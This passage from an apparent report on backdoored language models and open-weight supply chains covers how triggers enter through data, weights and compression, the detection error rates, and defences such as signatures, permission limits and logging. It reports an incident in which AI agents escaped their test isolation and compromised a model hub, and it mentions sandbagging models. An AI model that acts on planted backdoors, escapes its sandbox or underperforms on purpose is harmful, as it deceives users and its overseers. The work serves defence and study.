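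An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer options. Kaneko lists the routes by which a secret trigger rule can enter a model, including training labels, the random numbers used in training and direct changes to the weights. The known cryptographic backdoors use random numbers or direct weight changes. Labels alone can't give an attacker the same protection, because a defender with enough labeled examples can learn the rule too. Hiding a secret key in the weights doesn't help, because the key can get there only through the labels. This result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender will detect the backdoor.

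The link between learning and defense is also hard to apply to language models, because they have billions of weights and an enormous VC dimension, and the general voting method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but much more plausibly produces networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest that a defender with access to the whole training process might still find the trigger. If a model became deceptive by itself, they are wary of defenses that learn a substitute, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They would prefer methods that examine how the model reaches its answer, as the test for decision trees does.

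The removal guarantees apply least to language models, because there is no known rule for calculating the right reply to one prompt from the replies to random other prompts. Fine-tuning and weight edits have removed some backdoors from language models when the defender didn't know the trigger, but there is no proof that these methods will work on other backdoors.

The theorem about testers who see only answers applies most directly to customers who use a model over the internet. The provider could add a hidden behavior without changing the network, by putting an ordinary program in front of it that checks each request for a signature and passes signed requests to a different model. No efficient set of test prompts would reveal this.

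## Consequences for open release and model assurance

People who use a model over the internet mainly have to trust its provider, but those who download one have to trust everyone who has handled its weights or training data, many of whom may be strangers.

### From the developer to the user

The table follows a model that a company trains and publishes and that other people then alter and share.

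| Stage | How a backdoor could get in | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | An outsider publishes poisoned text on the web | The developer, who has the corpus |
| Fine-tuning data | A supplier delivers a poisoned dataset | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| Finished weights | An insider or intruder edits the stored file | The developer, by comparing it with an earlier saved copy |
| Public hub | An intruder swaps the file, or an impostor uploads a lookalike | The hub or the user, if the developer signs its releases |
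| Fine-tuned or merged copy | The person who made the copy plants it | The hub or the user, by comparison and scanning |
| Compressed copy | The person who compressed the model plants it, or compression activates one that was already there | The hub or the user, by testing the compressed version |
| Model in use | The trigger arrives in a request, file or web page | Whoever runs the model, by limiting and logging its actions |

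Nobody in this chain can do all the checks. Only the developer can search the pretraining data, and only the person running an agent knows which files and passwords it can reach. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the outside data and models it uses.

The model hub is also a possible point of entry. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI report cited by Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder with write access to stored models could replace the weights without changing the developer's name or description.

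*Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

### Thousands of altered copies

Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 of the "abliterated" models described earlier, which gives an idea of how many unofficial copies exist. Other counts differ because they use other search terms and dates. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic (Heretic is a tool for removing refusals).

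The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning. The researchers searched for 55 terms, followed the most active uploaders, and had a language model sort the 17,727 results. They ended up with 12,360 repositories:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
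| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals | 178 |

Most people who make these models do not compress them. At least 1,055 accounts produced original models, and 61 percent of those published only one. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, and the largest made 2,905. Nothing suggests that any of these accounts has planted a backdoor, but an intruder who took over the largest could tamper with thousands of models. A hub could cover just over half the compressed copies by auditing those three accounts.

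Making an uncensored model used to require some knowledge of how language models work inside. Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced the job to a single command. The number of new original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, so a check that depends on human experts would quickly fall behind.

Compression can also turn a hidden behavior on. Egashira, Staab and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that attackers can prepare a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. Earlier attacks worked only with simple rounding, but theirs targets GGUF, a family of formats commonly used to run models on personal computers. Even if the person who compresses the model is honest, a scan of the original would not establish the safety of the compressed copy, which is the version many users run.

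Unofficial copies of ordinary models are common too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads went to supervised fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models with further pretraining, and 4 percent to compressed models. About 7 percent went to models that people had altered at least twice, so their users depend on two or more editors as well as the developer.

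### What attackers have done so far

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against real users. The confirmed attacks through Hugging Face have used malicious code packaged with a model.

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a malicious repository that the security company HiddenLayer discovered in May 2026. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. It included a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers probably inflated the number. In November, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reported four more samples of real malware in models. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer,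 and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report.

Microsoft distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from malicious code that can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defense against such code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no program for them to find.

In 2023, according to Zeng and colleagues, the company Mithril Security edited a model with 6 billion weights to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model hub, as a demonstration. The model still performed normally on standard tests.

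The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. A victim would see a stolen password or a flaw in some code, either of which has many likelier explanations. Even a victim who suspected the model might not be able to prove it without the trigger. Microsoft's statement that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus covers only that technique. But attackers may have had little reason to tamper with weights while fake repositories and malicious code still work.

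### The arguments over open release

Much of the public argument over altered models concerns misuse, where the person downloading the model wants its harmful answers. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails." Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that mass distribution of such models is a different matter.

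Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, replies that removing refusals only makes a model answer questions and doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn". Hugging Face prohibits models designed for attacks on computer systems. In early October it took down a model whose maker had advertised it for such attacks, but similar models remained.

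With a backdoor, the person who downloads the model is a victim. Whether open release helps that person depends on whom they distrust.

Open release helps customers who distrust the original developer. A customer who can only send prompts has almost no way to check for a backdoor, and the cryptographic results show that in the worst case no set of prompts would reveal one. With the weights, the customer can scan the model, have an AI agent inspect it, or train it further to disrupt any backdoor. Comparing the model with its original doesn't help, because the customer distrusts the original.

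Open release creates a problem for users who trust a model's developer but distrust later copies, which may come from thousands of strangers. Customers of a closed model don't have to choose among such copies. Their remaining worry is that an insider or intruder at the provider will tamper with the model, and Zeng and colleagues advise developers of closed models to guard against this. Open release also provides the best remedy, since anyone can compare a copy with the published original. Cautious users can avoid most of the problem by downloading only the official release, unless they need something only the copies offer, such as a version small enough for a laptop.

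Open release is clearly worse when somebody finds a backdoor, because the provider of a closed model can replace it for every customer at once. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original uncensored model, in separate accounts and sometimes on separate sites, and concluded that removing the original leaves the copies available. The 936 copies from one large account have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but anyone who had already downloaded them still has them.

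Defensive research also relies on open weights. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could start working on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Nearly every detection and removal experiment described so far used open models for the same reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether to publish methods of attack. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) argues that documenting the threat is always better than not documenting it, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Zeng and colleagues were more cautious. They told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about Lazarus, spent months on defenses before publishing, and say that some vulnerabilities may need confidential work before they are disclosed. Kerckhoffs' principle fits their case imperfectly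 because it assumes that a secure design exists, and defenses against backdoors are still incomplete.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors. (The real share is unknown.) The detector for Lazarus edits caught 91.4 percent of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. At those rates it would flag

10 × 0.914 = 9.1 backdoored models and

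9,990 × 0.097 = 969 clean models.

Only about one in 107 flagged models would be backdoored. The detector wrongly flags less than a tenth of the clean models, but there are 999 clean models for every backdoored one.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that all checks have the same error rates and that the hub acts only on models that fail every check.

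| Checks failed | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 969 | 1 in 107 |
| Two | 8.4 | 94 | 1 in 12 |
| Three | 7.6 | 9 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

Each extra check removes about 90 percent of the remaining false alarms but also misses about 9 percent of the real backdoors. After three checks, the hub has missed 2.4 of the 10.

It is hard to find two checks whose errors are independent. Two programs that both look for unusually large weights will tend to flag the same odd but clean models. If half the clean models that failed one check also failed the other, 485 false alarms would remain after two checks, and only one flag in 59 would be correct. Combining checks that look at different things, such as a weight scan and a test of the model's behavior, would be better. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*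 describes a two-stage check for adapters.

A hub can also save money by running a cheap check on every model and an expensive one only on the models that the cheap check flags. In the Lazarus experiments, the AI auditor GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of edited models and about 1 percent of clean ones. If it examined the 978 models that the detector flagged, it would flag an average of 6.7 backdoored models and about 10 clean ones, so about two in five of the models it flagged would be backdoored. At an assumed $20 per audit, these audits would cost about $19,600, compared with $200,000 for auditing all 10,000 models.

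Those numbers are optimistic. The 1 percent comes from a single false alarm among 103 clean models, and a true rate of 5 percent would leave about 48 false alarms. The researchers also built part of the detector from what AI auditors had noticed, so the two checks are probably not fully independent. Both rates also come from only one kind of backdoor.

The same scan is much more useful for choosing a model than for accusing an uploader. Of the 10,000 models, 9,022 would pass the first check, and on average 0.86 of them would have a backdoor. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of containing one, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The trade publication AI News points out that Microsoft's trigger scanner doesn't repair models, so the main option after a flag is to discard the model. A user who can pick another model loses little, but a hub that discarded every flagged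 model would remove nearly a tenth of its clean models.

### What an assurance claim can rest on

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated team of testers or a certification body to examine AI models before using them in critical systems. They also advise combining several safeguards, because none is enough alone. Zeng and colleagues give similar advice. The safeguards differ in the resources they require and in what they can't show.

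The easiest safeguard is a record of the model's origin. A developer can publish a digital signature along with a digest, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if even one weight changes. Computing the digest of a 600-gigabyte model takes ten minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte per second. Getting everyone in the supply chain to sign what they publish is harder.

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) shows that test scores are poor evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with. An inexpensive language model designed backdoor edits for three small models. The attacks succeeded up to 99.2 percent of the time, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed by only 0.07 percentage points. One edit changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights, which checking the digest would reveal immediately. The fake OpenAI repository showed that download counts are no better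 as evidence, and Zeng and colleagues warn users against relying on popularity. But if an insider adds a backdoor before the developer signs the model, the digest will still match and the signature will still be valid.

Comparing a model with its declared original also takes little computing. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* presents an attack modeled on an existing editing method. The attack hardly changed the model's activations on clean inputs, but one row of altered weights stood out by about 32 standard deviations. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. However, as with the attacks described earlier, a poisoned fine-tune can look like a legitimate one. An uploader may also name the wrong original or none at all.

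Compressed copies should be easier to check than fine-tuned ones, because an auditor who knows the settings can often compress the source model again and see whether the result matches, without having to judge whether the changes look suspicious. A hub could then scan only 10a Labs' 3,471 originals instead of all 11,635 originals and compressed copies. At the earlier upper estimate of $72 per scan, this would cut the cost from about $838,000 to $250,000. A match shows that the model was compressed honestly, but it does not rule out the attack in *Mind the Gap*. The hub would still have to test how the compressed versions behave, at least for formats with known attacks.

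Precautionary cleaning avoids false alarms because the owner treats every model instead of deciding which ones have backdoors. Planting and unlearning a dummy backdoor in an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $30 by the earlier estimate, or $300,000 for 10,000 models of that size. Nearly all of that money would go to treating models without backdoors, and some of them would lose performance. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Cleaning also changes the weights, so the model no longer matches the developer's digest, and the owner has to keep a record showing that the mismatch came from the treatment and not from tampering.

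Limits on an agent's permissions work even if every earlier check has failed. The command in a Lazarus backdoor can be only a few words long, because it just has to download a larger program. Zeng and colleagues say that the agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit, limit the attack. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions.

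These limits take time and make agents less convenient to use. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the review takes 100 minutes a day, and the reviewer may soon approve commands without reading them. If only ten of those commands can do serious harm, reviewing just those takes five minutes. Permissions also don't stop a payload that is part of the agent's normal work. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, so an isolated environment won't stop it from writing code with a security flaw. Similarly, an image filter needs no special permission to wrongly label an image "safe".

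Monitoring can catch some of the harmful actions that permissions allow. Zeng and colleagues advise users to log commands, file changes and network connections. An unexpected connection to an unknown server is suspicious whatever the trigger was. But logging has to continue for as long as the agent runs, and a person or program has to read the log. The log may also record the theft of a password only after it has happened. A long period without alarms shows only that the payload has not visibly appeared, and the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

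A certificate should apply to one exact set of files and list the checks performed on them. An auditor can verify almost completely that a copy matches the developer's signed release. A clean scan provides weaker assurance, and its value depends on which backdoors the scanner has been tested against. Zeng and colleagues want hubs to display a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, along with a warning that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

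### Rules and standards

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, mentions this threat directly. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It requires them to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). It does not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model may therefore have to address a threat that no available scanner can rule out. Records of origin and limits on the system are probably the easiest measures to document.

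The act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models must carry out adversarial testing and maintain adequate cybersecurity, which can help prevent tampering by insiders and intruders. These duties are much less likely to apply to someone who uploads an altered copy. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor took two and a half hours on one chip, far below that threshold.

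NIST's voluntary 2024 recommendations on secure development of generative AI advise developers to analyze data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it, and to track where the data came from when they know. Following this advice reduces the risk from poisoned data, but a user who downloads the finished model usually cannot repeat the check.

Outside evaluators have no general right to inspect a model. Unless the weights are public, they have only the access the developer agrees to give. But under the EU AI Act, when the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may appoint independent experts and request access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.

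What evaluators can find depends heavily on their access to the model and its training data. In the UK auditing game, fine-tuning exposed one of the two sandbagging models, and in Anthropic's game, the training data helped the teams. An evaluator also needs some way to confirm that customers will get the same model that was evaluated. A matching digest is enough for a download, but customers of an online service have to trust the provider or rely on an evaluator who can inspect the system that serves them.
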